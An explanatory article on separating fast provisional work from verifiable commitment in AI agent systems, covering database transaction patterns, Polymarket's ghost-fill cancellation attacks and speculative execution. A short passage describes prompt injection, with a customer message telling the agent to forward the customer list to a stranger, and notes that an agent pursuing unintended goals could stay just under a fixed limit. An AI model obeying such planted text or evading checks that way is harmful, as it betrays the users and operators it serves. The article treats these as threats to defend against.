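# Fast untrusted execution and slow verifiable commitment in AI agent architectures

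## Doing work provisionally and making it final

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Some agent systems split this work into two layers. In the provisional layer, the agent works fast, nobody trusts its results yet, and the system can still discard them. In the committed layer, effects are final, and someone other than the agent can check the record of them. An effect is any change or disclosure that an agent's action causes outside the agent's working memory. The commit point between the layers is the moment after which the system can no longer withdraw an effect on its own. The idea is older than agents. Databases have worked this way for decades, some cryptocurrency exchanges match trades on ordinary servers and settle them on a blockchain, and software teams often give a new version to a few users before releasing it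 to everyone.

### A file, a record and an email

Suppose a customer writes to a company to report a change of address, and an agent handles the message. The agent edits its own working copy of a delivery schedule, changes the address in the customer's record, and emails the customer a confirmation. An hour later, someone notices that two customers share a name and that the agent picked the wrong one.

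The file is easy to put right because the agent edited a copy, which the system deletes. The record is harder because, although the company can write the old address back, the database held the wrong one for an hour and the warehouse may have printed a label from it. Writing the old address back is a compensation, a second action that offsets an effect already made. The email is an irreversible effect. A second email can apologise for it but cannot undo its delivery. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a catalogue of software designs, gives a similar example in which a phone call asks a customer to ignore a letter mailed in error.

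*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) draws much the same distinction, sorting actions into three classes. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. Protected actions, such as ordinary database updates, can be undone, and the system must undo them if the work fails. Real actions cannot be undone. Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings, and his rule is that such actions wait until commit.

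The email is plainly a real action, but the status of the record update depends on where the record is kept. An update inside the company's own database is protected. If the update goes to a separate service that makes every request final on arrival, the agent's system can no longer undo it. Gray gives a similar example of a travel agent who has booked flights, cars and hotels for a customer who then cancels. Each booking is already final for the company that accepted it, so the travel agent has to run a further transaction to reverse it. Many of the tools that AI agents use probably also make each request final on arrival.

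An action's class also depends more on the setting than on the tool. Editing a file is close to a real action if another program publishes that file every minute, while an email still in a queue can be discarded as easily as a draft.

### How an agent acts, and why nobody should trust its output

*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which an agent observes its environment, calls the language model to choose the next action, executes it, looks at the result, and repeats. The model only produces text. In a tool call, that text names a function and its arguments, such as "update record" with a customer number and an address, and a separate component, the executor, carries it out. Some agents also run whatever code the model writes. According to *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the surrounding software typically treats each call as an independent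 operation. It checks or approves the request, runs the tool directly against the real system, and loads the result into the agent's memory.

The most obvious reason to distrust the requests is error. An O'Reilly article describes a trading agent that misreads a number and tries to buy 15,500 ether, a cryptocurrency, for about $40 million. A fixed limit of $50,000 stops the order. Another reason is prompt injection, where someone plants text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. The customer's message about the new address could include an instruction to forward the customer list to a stranger. The model may also have learned goals in training that its operator never intended.

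These causes call for different checks. A simple limit catches many errors because they occur without regard to the limit. An attacker, or a model pursuing its own goal, can deliberately stay under it, for example by placing an order for $49,000.

The O'Reilly article recommends treating an agent's output like a form from an untrusted user. The output counts only as a claim about the agent's intended action, which fixed code checks against hard rules. Such code is one kind of validator, the program, model or person that decides whether to commit a pending effect. The article acknowledges that checking adds delay, lowers throughput and requires stricter formats, and it considers these drawbacks too great for simple summarising. For an agent that moves money, it weighs the delay of a 200-millisecond check against the risk of a duplicate $50,000 order.

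### When the tool's return is the commit point

The simple loop has no separate commit step, so a tool call's effect stands once the tool returns. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems this causes, most of which can occur in the address task. If the email goes out and the record update then fails, the customer has confirmation of a change that never happened. If the system tries two plans in parallel and keeps the better one, the other plan's changes remain. If a second agent edits the record between this agent's read and its write, the later write can overwrite the earlier one. Restoring a saved checkpoint resets the agent's memory but leaves the email in the customer's inbox.

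Even the response to a write is poor evidence of whether the write took effect. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, point out that a response can time out after the write has committed. The agent then sees a failure even though the write succeeded, and a second attempt duplicates it. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a retry is safe only with evidence that the first attempt did not run, that repetition is harmless, or that something removes the duplicate.

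Long tasks make these problems worse. In *Agents Are Not Just a Model Problem. They Are an Execution Problem*, Dai describes an agent moving a company's data to a new system. By step 12, it has emptied the old tables and redirected live traffic. At step 13, two hours in, a service rejects its request for exceeding a usage limit, and the agent crashes. If it restarts from step 1, the old tables are already empty. The scenario is an illustration, but this failure could happen even if the model reasoned well.

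### What databases already offer

Database engineers met most of these problems decades ago, and the agent systems reuse their answers, sometimes under new names.

A transaction is a group of actions that a system completes as a whole or not at all. Gray traces the concept to contract law, where the parties negotiate for as long as they like and a signature then binds them all at once. If a transaction aborts instead of committing, none of its protected or real actions are visible to anyone else. If the delivery schedule and the customer record were in one database, a single transaction could cover both, but it could cover the email only by holding it back until the transaction commits.

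To keep that promise through a crash, a database uses a write-ahead log. Before changing anything in place, it records the change it is about to make, typically with the old and new values. After a crash it reads the log and either finishes the interrupted work or reverses it. For a change of address, the log entry is a single line. The method suits agents in general badly, as Balakrishnan and colleagues explain, because an agent's action can be arbitrary code with no list of old and new values and no defined way to undo it. Dai proposes a looser version, an "effect log", which records the intention before each call and the outcome after it, so that a restarted agent can at least find out what has already happened.

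Optimistic concurrency control deals with several parties changing the same data. The usual protection is a lock, which keeps others away from a record while one transaction uses it. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, argued that a system may need the lock only in the worst case, and gave transactions three phases instead. In the read phase, the transaction reads freely and writes only to private copies. In the validation phase, the system checks for conflicts. In the write phase, the private copies become the shared data. The simplest version of the check lets a transaction through only if

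$$R \cap W_t = \varnothing$$

for every transaction $t$ that committed after this one began, where $R$ is the set of objects this transaction read and $W_t$ the set that $t$ wrote. If the check fails, the transaction starts again.

This is probably the closest ancestor of the provisional layer, but applying it to agents raises two difficulties. First, Kung and Robinson assumed that transactions with very long read phases would be rare. Their system keeps only a limited number of recent write sets, and a transaction that outlasts them fails validation. An agent that reasons for minutes over a customer record has such a read phase, and every restart requires another round of model calls. Second, the check can reject work unnecessarily. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a routine audit note and a failed quality test both raise the version number of a data snapshot, but only the failed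 test is a reason to stop. A related problem arises if the data change between the check and the write. *AstronOS* (2026), a design for long-running agents, prevents this by repeating the freshness check inside the commit.

Two-phase commit, which Gray compares to a wedding, extends a transaction across several systems. A coordinator asks each participant whether it is ready, and a participant that agrees gives up the right to back out alone. If all agree, the coordinator announces the commit, and if any refuses, everything aborts. The company's customer database and its billing system could change the address together in this way. An ordinary email service has no "ready" state in which it holds a message until the coordinator decides.

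A saga is an alternative to one big transaction when that transaction is impossible or would tie up data for too long. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed breaking a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, between which other transactions can run. The system guarantees that either all the smaller transactions complete or compensating transactions amend the ones that did. In the address task, each step would commit immediately, and the system would keep the old address so that it could write it back if a later step failed.

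Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* warns that compensations can fail and may not return the data to its original state, which makes the guarantee weaker than it sounds. Restoring the old state may overwrite changes that others have made since. Gray's last resort was a compensation that asks a person for help. Sagas therefore need a place for steps that have no compensation, and Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls the point of no return a "pivot transaction". Irreversible steps should come after every critical validation, so the email should be sent last.

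Even when a program sends the email last, it may crash after changing the record and before sending the email. An outbox closes this gap. *Pattern: Transactional outbox* (Richardson, 2025) describes a version in which a service stores the outgoing message in the same database transaction that changes the record, and a separate process sends it afterwards. If the transaction aborts, there is no message to send. Gray had earlier described the same technique for real actions, using a log of deferred operations that the system does not carry out until after commit. In agent systems, a validator can also inspect a pending email in the outbox and cancel it.

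An outbox may send the same message twice. If the sending process crashes after it sends a message but before it records having done so, it sends the message again on restart. Richardson's answer is that the receiver must tolerate repeats. Software can do that by recording message numbers and ignoring any it has already seen, but a customer who is sent a duplicate email will still receive both copies.

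The standard way to handle repeated requests between programs is the idempotency key, a unique value that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiver can recognise a retry. (An operation is idempotent if doing it many times has the same result as doing it once.) *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a draft internet standard, specifies that the receiver processes the first request normally, answers a later copy with the stored result, and rejects a request that reuses the key with different contents. Agents add a complication because a model asked to try again may word the email slightly differently. The O'Reilly design computes the key from the task, the step and the action's parameters. It leaves out the state of the world so that a retry ten seconds later still counts as the same order after the price has moved. But reworded text would change the parameters,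 and therefore the key, so the safe course is to resend the stored request rather than ask the model for a new one.

### No settled name

These designs have no common name, so a search for one term will miss most of the work that uses others. Mohammadi and colleagues write about transactional tool use, and Chen and colleagues about semantic transactions. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines an agentic transaction as a bounded run of model and tool calls that commits only if the task's conditions hold. *AstronOS* uses the term "Prepare-Execute-Check-Commit", and Zheng and colleagues study "commit guards". GitHub calls its variant "safe outputs", and work on proceeding before confirmation uses the term "speculative actions".

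The meaning of "commit" also varies. For Chen and colleagues, an effect commits when it becomes durable or externally visible and automatic rollback can no longer undo it, which is close to the commit point as defined above. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a commit is the moment a write executes and the data change. Mohammadi and colleagues use the word for final settlement, which may come well after a hotel has seen the booking. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' log, the commit entry comes before the action runs and authorizes it.

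### Four meanings of "verifiable"

A claim that an agent's committed work is verifiable can mean at least four things.

It can mean that nobody has altered the record. A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect later changes or deletions, often using a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before.

Commitment can mean that someone authorised the action. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a strict form of this. The system checks a proposed effect against the current goal and issues a single-use reservation for it. The executor may then commit only that exact effect, and a policy change before the commit cancels the reservation.

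Verification can mean confirming that a computation ran as claimed. If another company's server reports that it applied the agreed checks, an outsider may want to rerun them or see a mathematical proof that they ran.

It can also mean that the action was right. An unaltered record, a valid authorisation and a faithful computation together do not establish this. In the address task, the log may be intact, the agent may have been fully authorised to change addresses and email customers, and every program may have run exactly as described, but the address still belongs to somebody else. *Work Agents* (2026) makes the same point about single tool calls, whose acceptance does not establish that the task succeeded.

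The designers are mostly careful about this. Mohammadi and colleagues leave the meaning of an action out of scope but let users attach their own check. Balakrishnan and colleagues concede that a language model acting as validator will not always catch an unsafe action. They note that fixed rules give hard guarantees, but only for properties that someone can define precisely. A rule can establish that an order is under $50,000 or that a postcode exists, but it can establish that the agent has the right customer only if somebody thought to require, say, that the message came from the email address on file.

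## Hybrid exchanges: trades matched off the blockchain and settled on it

Hybrid cryptocurrency exchanges match buyers with sellers on ordinary servers and then settle each trade on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Developers have used this design since 2018. An exchange can state exactly what makes a trade valid. Both parties must have agreed to the terms, the buyer must have the money, and the seller must have the goods. Hybrid exchanges write these conditions into a public program. Anyone can read the ledger, including its record of failed settlements, and count how often a reported trade did not settle.

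### Why exchanges match trades elsewhere

A conventional exchange constantly updates an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell. Doing this on a blockchain is slow and expensive because every computer in the network repeats each step, and users pay a fee, called gas, for the computation. In *Lissy*, Moosavi and Clark (2021) tested the limit by writing an order-book exchange for Ethereum as a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain. A blockchain adds transactions in batches called blocks. Even with the best of five data structures, the exchange could execute at most 152 trades per block, which left no room for other transactions.

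Moosavi and Clark cut the gas cost by 99.88% when they moved the exchange to Arbitrum, a separate network that processes transactions and lets others challenge the results. Other exchanges kept only settlement on the blockchain. In Moosavi and Clark's comparison, traders on those exchanges get high performance and low fees but cannot be certain that their orders are executed fairly.

Polymarket is a prediction market that runs as a hybrid exchange. People trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. It averaged about 1.75 million settlement transactions a day in the year to August 2026, according to *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2026).

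### One order on Polymarket

Suppose a trader wants to buy 100 "Yes" shares in some event at up to 55 cents each. As Polymarket's *Order Lifecycle* describes, the trader's software writes an order that names the outcome, side, price, size and time, and signs it with the trader's private key. The money stays in the trader's wallet, but the trader has already granted the exchange's smart contract an allowance, which is permission to take up to a set amount from that wallet.

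The order goes to the operator, the service Polymarket runs on its own servers. The operator checks the signature, the balance, the allowance and the price format. If somebody is already offering Yes shares at 55 cents or less, the operator matches the two orders. Otherwise, the new order waits in the book. After a match, the operator immediately reports a fill to both sides, although nothing on the blockchain has changed yet.

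The operator then sends the matched orders to the contract on Polygon, a blockchain that adds a block roughly every two seconds. The contract verifies the signatures again. According to Shen and colleagues, the version in use until April 2026 also rechecked four conditions that could have changed since the match:

- Each order's serial number must still be current.
- Each owner must still hold enough money or shares.
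- The allowance must still cover the transfer.
- The wallet receiving the shares must accept them.

If every check passes, the contract swaps the money and the shares in a single step. If any check fails, the blockchain reverts the transaction, discarding all its changes, but the operator still pays the gas fee.

Polymarket labels a trade "matched" once its orders are paired, "mined" once its transaction is in a block, and "confirmed" once it is final. A trade whose settlement fails can be labeled "retrying" before it is labeled "failed". Only "confirmed" and "failed" are end states. The order book is therefore the provisional layer, and the blockchain is the committed layer. The contract validates trades, and confirmation is the commit point.

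### What the signature prevents

The signature stops the operator from inventing a trade or worsening its terms. The operator cannot charge the trader 60 cents for a Yes share or buy 200 shares instead of 100, because the contract would reject the order. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Exchange Smart Contracts* (2022), an audit of Polymarket's original contract, credits the signatures with minimising how much users must trust the central part of the exchange.

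This protection covers only what the trader signs. ChainSecurity found that an early version left the fee rate out of the signed data, so an operator could always have charged the maximum. Polymarket fixed this, but in April 2026 it deliberately removed the fee rate from the signed data again. Polymarket's *Migrating to CLOB V2* explains that the operator now sets fees when orders are matched, and that the signed data no longer includes an order's expiry time either. The contract still caps the fee, by default at 5%, according to Polymarket's notes on the code. Traders now apparently depend on the operator to enforce expiry times.

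The signature also does not control which orders, if any, the operator matches, or in what sequence. ChainSecurity therefore concluded that operators "have to be fully trusted".

A dishonest operator could abuse this power by front-running, which means trading ahead of an order it sees coming. Suppose an order arrives for 10,000 Yes shares at up to 55 cents while the cheapest sellers are asking 52. The operator could buy those shares for $5,200 and sell them to the trader for $5,500. The trader's signature would still be valid because the trader agreed to pay up to 55 cents.

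The Polymarket example is hypothetical, but operators of other venues have exploited their access to customers' orders. *SoK* (Arote, Saiz and Kiffer, 2026), a survey of private order matching, cites cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission brought against dark pools, which hide orders from the public. At one of them, ITG, a secret trading desk used live feeds of subscribers' orders.

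Khalil, Gervais and Felley (2019), in *TEX*, proposed a hybrid exchange in which traders, rather than the operator, choose the sequence in which their trades execute. The matching system enforces that sequence. The settlement system is meant to protect a trader's assets even if the operator colludes with every other trader. It cannot keep the service running, however, and Khalil and colleagues concede that the exchange could become a point of failure. TEX also hides the contents of orders at first, and Moosavi and Clark point out that traders must therefore come back in a second round to reveal them.

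*Clockwork*, a design from MIT, encrypts orders inside a puzzle that takes a known minimum time to solve, so the exchange can prove to a user that it did not front-run them. Arote and colleagues observe that designs in this family move trust from the operator to a cryptographic assumption, a group of parties who must not collude, or a hardware maker.

### How a delay becomes a free option

All of these designs protect traders from the exchange. In 2026, Polymarket's larger problem was traders who exploited the delay between match and settlement.

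Shen and colleagues illustrate it with a market on whether the price of Bitcoin will rise over a five-minute period. In the last few seconds, a trader buys "Up" shares. The operator matches the order and reports the fill, but the period ends with Bitcoin down before the settlement enters a block. The trader then makes one of the contract's conditions false, for instance by invalidating the order's serial number, and pays a high fee so that this change enters the block before the settlement. The settlement reverts, which cancels the losing bet. Had Bitcoin risen, the trader would have let the trade settle and collected the winnings.

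Some numbers show how much this is worth. Suppose the trader buys 100 Up shares at 50 cents, and Up really does have an even chance. An honest trader gains $50 or loses $50 and expects to break even. A trader who can always cancel gains $50 or loses almost nothing, for an expected profit of about $25. The other side of the trade either loses $50 or gains nothing, so it expects to lose $25. In general, if a share costs $p$, wins with probability $\pi$, and costs $c$ to cancel, the expected profit per share is

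$$\pi(1-p) - (1-\pi)c$$

instead of the honest trader's $\pi - p$. At a fair price, where $p = \pi$, and with a negligible cancellation cost, this comes to $p(1-p)$. It is largest at 50 cents and shrinks towards zero as the outcome becomes certain.

In finance, an option is the right to go through with a trade without the obligation to do so. Options normally cost money, but here one is nearly free. Traders quoted in van Haaster's *Polymarket Traders Allege Settlement Exploit Targeting Liquidity Providers* say a cancellation costs less than one unit of Polygon's currency, which was worth about 7.5 cents in August 2026.

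The contract's second check resembles the validation phase in Kung and Robinson's optimistic method, except that their method assumes conflicts are accidental and every party wants its transaction to finish. On Polymarket, a party to the trade could create the conflict deliberately, and would want to whenever the trade had turned out badly for it. Two-phase commit avoids this because a participant that has declared itself ready may no longer back out on its own. Polymarket's traders declared themselves ready by signing, but they could still change the conditions that the contract checked.

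Polymarket tries to reserve funds by limiting each new order to the trader's balance minus the unfilled part of existing orders. But this reservation exists only in the operator's records, so a trader with an ordinary wallet could still move the money on the blockchain.

### How often it happened

Shen and colleagues use the term "ghost fill" for a reported fill whose settlement reverts, and "cancellation attack" when a participant causes the revert on purpose. To count ghost fills, they searched a public copy of Polygon's records and found 2,037,304 reverted settlements sent to Polymarket's contracts between 15 August 2025 and 15 August 2026. That is roughly 0.3% of all settlements, estimated from the average daily volume, but the failures came in bursts. On the worst day, 8.5% of settlements reverted. In the worst hour, on 4 May 2026, 24.3% did (23,596 of 97,048).

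They then retrieved a step-by-step trace of each failed transaction to find which check it had failed. When the cause was a missing balance, a missing allowance or an outdated serial number, they looked for an earlier transaction by which the participant had caused it. They excluded cases where another trade had used up the balance. When a participant's wallet had rejected the shares, they counted the rejection as an attack. Using these rules, they attributed 994,196 reverts, or 48.8%, to deliberate cancellation.

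The attribution looks fairly solid, since Shen and colleagues found no misclassifications in the 1,527 cases they checked by hand, although no independent list of attacks exists to test the rules against. The behaviour also looks deliberate. Transactions that caused cancellations typically offered 9.7 times the usual gas price in their block. Of the wallets that refused shares, 93.4% had a non-standard component in place of the usual one, compared with 0.35% of a sample of other participants' wallets.

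About 927,000 of the remaining 1.04 million reverts were balance shortfalls that did not meet the rules. Some of these reported fills failed without any attack. For example, a trader may place several orders at once that their balance can cover individually but not together. One market-making bot had 1,103 failures this way. Another 21,076 reverts came from a fault in Polymarket's fee check, which rejected legitimate sales.

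The failed trades involved $1.83 billion of collateral, but the median was only $11, and the money stayed with its owners. A more telling figure is the loss that each cancellation avoided. If a buyer paid $c$ dollars for $q$ shares that each turned out to be worth $x$, cancelling avoided a loss of

$$c - qx.$$

Cancelling a $50 purchase of 100 shares avoids a $50 loss if the shares lose, and gives up a $50 gain, counted as minus $50, if they win. If prices were roughly fair and traders had cancelled without regard to the outcome, these amounts would have nearly balanced. Instead, the cancelled orders, worth $141.3 million in total, would have lost their owners a net $103.7 million, or 73 cents per dollar.

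The $103.7 million figure is calculated as if the traders would have placed the same orders without being able to cancel them. Many surely would not have, so the figure is not an estimate of theft. Shen and colleagues do not estimate the attackers' profits, because these often went to separate accounts and were mixed with ordinary trading. One wallet's record does show the effect of being able to cancel. The wallet traded in 360 markets, all five-minute cryptocurrency markets, and cancelled 120 times. Of the 287 positions it allowed to settle, 286 won.

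### What the two upgrades changed

Polymarket replaced its exchange contract on 28 April 2026. The new version has no serial numbers, so traders can no longer use them to invalidate orders. Instead of cancelling orders on the blockchain, users can pause their own accounts, but the pause takes effect only after a delay, which is 100 blocks by default. That is more than three minutes, probably too long to avoid a settlement already on its way.

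The attackers switched to exploiting the conditions that remained. The new contract had 862,423 reverts in its first week, nearly as many as the old one had in the more than eight months measured. The table shows how Shen and colleagues classified the deliberate cancellations.

| What the participant did | Before the new contract | After | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused delivery of the shares | 47,524 | 748,104 | 795,628 |
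| Moved the money away | 127,844 | 15,218 | 143,062 |
| Reduced the allowance | 20,792 | 8,924 | 29,716 |
| Invalidated the serial number | 25,790 | 0 | 25,790 |
| All | 221,950 | 772,246 | 994,196 |

On 4 May, the second upgrade introduced deposit wallets, which take away a trader's power to move funds or change allowances before settlement. Polymarket's *Deposit Wallets* explains that the owner still signs each transfer or approval but submits it through a relayer, a service that forwards it to the blockchain. Within two days the daily revert rate fell from about 8% to 0.3%, and it averaged 0.04% for the rest of the study. Polymarket was also blacklisting attackers' accounts at the time, so the wallets may not account for the whole drop.

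Deposit wallets come close to providing the promise that two-phase commit requires, because a trader who has signed can no longer easily back out alone. But they also make traders depend more on the company. Since 11 November 2026, for example, Polymarket's relayer has forwarded only transactions that involve its own contracts and a short list of others.

Even so, the gap remains, because the operator still reports a fill before the conditions for settlement are locked. At average volume, a 0.04% failure rate means about 700 failed settlements a day. Shen and colleagues describe the second upgrade as moving participants to the new wallets, but according to Polymarket the new wallets are meant for new users, and people with older wallets can keep using them. Polymarket also holds some incoming orders briefly and repeats its checks before matching them. Since September, this hold has been 150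 milliseconds on cryptocurrency markets. The repeated checks happen before the match, so they cannot catch changes made after it.

Another change may have made the option less valuable. In August, Polymarket began settling its five-minute cryptocurrency markets on an average price instead of a single final price. The average first covered 30 seconds and later 60. By the last few seconds, much of the average is already fixed, so share prices should be closer to zero or $1, where $p(1-p)$ is small.

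Shen and colleagues also recommended that Polymarket lock a trader's collateral on the blockchain when the trader places an order, so that it only matches orders backed by money already set aside. Their more ambitious recommendation was to move settlement to a dedicated, faster blockchain, so that trades settle almost as soon as they are matched.

### The same gap in other markets

Marketplaces for NFTs, which are unique digital tokens often tied to artworks, have long used the same hybrid design, in which a buyer or seller signs an order off the blockchain and a contract settles it later. These trades also have a gap between match and settlement, but Shen and colleagues found no ghost fills at the one NFT marketplace they list. They attribute this to NFT prices rarely moving during the gap. A buyer who agrees to pay $500 for a token will usually still want it at that price a few seconds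 later, so the ability to cancel is worth almost nothing. In a five-minute Bitcoin market, the price can move enough in those few seconds to determine whether a share is worth $1 or nothing.

On Polymarket, 99.2% of the cancellations in which a wallet rejected its shares occurred in recurring cryptocurrency markets. This pattern supports the explanation, although evidence from a single marketplace is weak.

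Shen and colleagues found that other prediction markets reuse the design in 167 independent contracts across 10 blockchains, holding at least $23 million. They confirmed ghost fills on four of these platforms. On one, 1,104 of 6,448 settlements reverted in a single day. None has seen attacks on Polymarket's scale, which they attribute to lower liquidity, less frequent trading and smaller rewards for cancelling. If they are right, a copy could run for years without trouble and then become a target once enough money arrives, even if its code hasn't changed.

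### Agents that act on a reported fill

Shen and colleagues list AI agents and trading bots among those most exposed to ghost fills. An agent's software receives a "matched" message within moments and can easily treat the trade as complete before it has settled on the blockchain.

Suppose an agent finds Yes shares at 48 cents on Polymarket and No shares in the same event at 49 cents elsewhere. Buying 100 of each costs $97 and pays $100 whatever happens. The agent buys the Yes shares, sees the fill, and relies on it to buy the No shares. If the Polymarket trade then reverts, the agent is left with an unhedged $49 bet on No, even though its reasoning was sound.

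Shen and colleagues describe a real attack of this type on bots. In a market on Olympic speed skating, someone used ten wallets to post what looked like a mispriced set of outcomes. A bot began buying the set, and the attacker cancelled some of the trades. This left the bot with a lopsided position, which it sold at a loss to a low bid the attacker had placed in advance. The wallet behind that bid later collected $4,415.37.

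A low average failure rate protects an agent less than it appears to, because attackers cancel the trades they are about to lose, which are the ones their counterparties are about to win. An agent that sees one fill in 2,500 fail might dismiss the failures as noise, even though they fall mostly on its best trades. Ghost fills can also mislead agents that never trade with an attacker. Van Haaster reports that the odds in one market jumped from about 0.6% to nearly 30%, which some traders blamed on repeated failed matches, though nobody confirmed the cause. An agent that reads prices as probabilities would have accepted the distorted figure.

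The obvious defence is to wait, and Polymarket's developer guide includes a separate step for this after an order matches. Since July 2026, Polymarket has returned a trade number instead of a blockchain transaction number when certain immediate orders match. Developers who need the transaction number have to request it repeatedly until it appears or the trade fails. Even then, the transaction may still revert, so the agent should wait for "confirmed" before doing anything it cannot reverse, such as emailing a client that the purchase is complete.

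If the agent waits for the Yes trade to become final, the No shares at 49 cents may be gone. An agent that cannot wait can still limit its exposure to unconfirmed fills at any one time. In the example, a limit of ten unconfirmed shares would reduce the possible loss from $49 to $4.90.

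## Speculative execution: agents that run ahead of confirmation

An agent spends much of its time waiting for a model to finish reasoning, a website to respond, or a test suite to run. In speculative execution, a fast model guesses what the slow step will produce, and the system starts the next step from that guess while it waits. It keeps the early work only if the slow step confirms the guess. Processors have long executed instructions this way. The provisional layer here only saves time, since the slow path would reach the same result without it.

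### Guessing the next request

Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Actions*, treat everything an agent waits for as a request that eventually returns a response, whether it goes to a language model, a tool or a person. The actor is whatever gives the authoritative response. The speculator is a faster model that guesses it. A step runs as follows:

1. The system sends the real request to the actor.
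2. Meanwhile, the speculator guesses one or more likely responses.
3. For each guess, the system works out which request the agent would make next if the guess were right, and sends that request early.
4. When the actor responds, the system works out the true next request. If it has already sent an identical one, it uses that result. Otherwise, it discards the early work and sends the true request as usual.

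In the address task, the agent might wait several seconds for a customer lookup. The speculator guesses which customer the lookup will return, and the system starts fetching data on that customer's pending deliveries. If the lookup returns someone else, the system discards that data.

The equivalence check in the last step compares requests, so a guess that is wrong in its details can still be useful if it leads to the same next request.

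Because the system acts on guesses that may be wrong, Ye and colleagues restrict early actions to those that are harmless to repeat, can be reversed, or run in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. They warn against carrying out deletions or orders on a guess. They count a refund as reversing a wrong guess. This is generous, since a refund compensates for a charge without erasing it, and the customer may see both.

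### Four tests

In the chess test, GPT-5 played against itself. While one player reasoned at length about its move, a low-effort version of the same model guessed the move, and the opponent began analysing a reply to each guess. With three guesses per move, one of them was right 54.7% of the time, which shortened the game by 19.5%. A single guess was right 31.3% of the time and shortened the game by 11.8%. These are averages over five runs of 30 steps.

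In two other tests, Ye and colleagues measured only how often the guesses were right. In simulated retail conversations, the speculator predicted a customer's message, and the requests needed to answer it, while the customer was still typing. It got 22% to 38% of the requests right, depending on the model. Ye and colleagues infer that the agent could answer immediately in about a third of turns. That seems optimistic, because a turn may need several requests and all of them have to be right. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each take several Wikipedia searches to answer, the speculator predicted up to 46% of the next requests correctly when it had three guesses, with a reworded search counted as a miss.

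The fourth test dropped the confirmation step. Every second, a fast model adjusted a Linux setting that controls how long a program runs before giving way to another, and a slower model overwrote its choice every 10 to 15 seconds. Together they found the best setting in about 13 seconds, while the slow model alone took about 200. Ye and colleagues call this version "lossy" because the guesses took effect on the live machine before anything confirmed them. That was tolerable because each new setting replaces the last.

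### What a guess saves and what it wastes

Suppose a slow step takes $a = 10$ seconds, a guess takes $b = 2$ seconds, and the guess is right with probability $p = 0.4$. Without speculation, two steps take 20 seconds. With speculation, the second step starts after 2 seconds instead of 10. If the guess is right, both steps finish after 12 seconds, which saves 8. If it is wrong, the second step starts again at 10 seconds and the task takes 20 seconds as before. The expected saving is

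$$p(a-b) = 0.4 \times 8 = 3.2 \text{ seconds}.$$

A wrong guess wastes the 2 seconds of guessing and the 8 seconds for which the early step ran before the system stopped it. The expected waste is

$$(1-p)\,a = 0.6 \times 10 = 6 \text{ seconds}$$

of computing, so the system discards nearly two seconds of work for each second it saves.

In a longer task, the simplest version makes no new guess during a step that it started early. A fraction $p/(1+p)$ of the steps therefore get a head start, and the share of time saved approaches

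$$\frac{p}{1+p}\left(1-\frac{b}{a}\right).$$

The saving in the example is about 23%, and it cannot exceed 50% even if the guesses are instant and always right. Ye and colleagues derive a similar formula for steps of random length. They show that guessing several steps ahead removes the factor $1/(1+p)$, which would raise the saving in the example to 32%.

Making several guesses at once helps less than it would if the guesses were independent. In chess, at least one of three guesses was right 54.7% of the time, compared with the 68% expected if they were independent and each was right 31.3% of the time. Each guess also costs money, so Ye and colleagues recommend adding another only while the extra chance of success, multiplied by the value of the time saved, exceeds its cost. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) notes that providers charge three to eight times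 as much for text a model writes as for text it reads, so running a step early risks more money when that step writes a long document.

The formula also assumes that all steps take equally long. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AOSpec*, examined 1,921 agent runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Only 17% of tool calls lasted a second or more, but they accounted for 97% of the time spent in tools, so guessing all the other calls correctly would save almost no time. Applying the *Speculative Actions* method to recorded runs reduced the median task time only from 229 to 226 seconds. The method started each tool while the model was still writing the request for it, so it saved only the writing time, which is much shorter than a long tool run. Starting earlier means guessing several steps in a row, and the chance of guessing them all correctly fell from 20.9% for one step to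 1.2% for five.

### Starting out of order and committing in order

*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) targets those slow calls, mainly the builds and tests that keep coding agents waiting. It is named after Robert Tomasulo, who in 1967 published a method for running a processor's instructions as soon as their inputs are ready, even if earlier instructions are unfinished. Modern processors combine this method with a buffer that makes the results visible only in the program's original order.

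In TomasuLLM, the main agent chooses every action, while a smaller model drafts the actions the agent will probably choose next. Another model predicts what each drafted action will return, so the smaller model can keep drafting without waiting for the real results. The system runs each drafted action in a copy-on-write overlay, a private view of the files that shares the originals and copies only what the action changes. The system records the file versions each action read, the files the action looked for but didn't find, and the changes it made.

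When the main agent chooses its next action, the system checks the matching draft before using its result:

- The draft must be exactly the action the agent chose.
- Everything it read must still be current.
- Its output must be intact and in the standard form for that tool, which leaves out details such as running times.
- Its changes must still be possible to apply.

If the draft passes, the agent gets the real output at once and the system merges the changes into the real workspace. If it fails, the system discards the overlay and runs the action normally. Checking what the draft read is essentially optimistic concurrency control for files. The predicted output never reaches the main agent. If the prediction was wrong, the system discards any later drafts that relied on it.

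In one recorded run, the system ran a syntax check early, but the agent then edited the file, so the system discarded the result and ran the check again. A test of a running server had to wait because the server had not yet restarted with the new code, so the system had no restarted server to copy. The system never runs restarts, guessed edits, final submissions or untraceable network calls early.

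Yu and colleagues compared TomasuLLM with the same agent running one step at a time.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Time in tools without speculation | Speedup | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (reported software bugs) | 100 | 35% | 1.31× | 24% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 28 | 40% | 1.35× | 26% |
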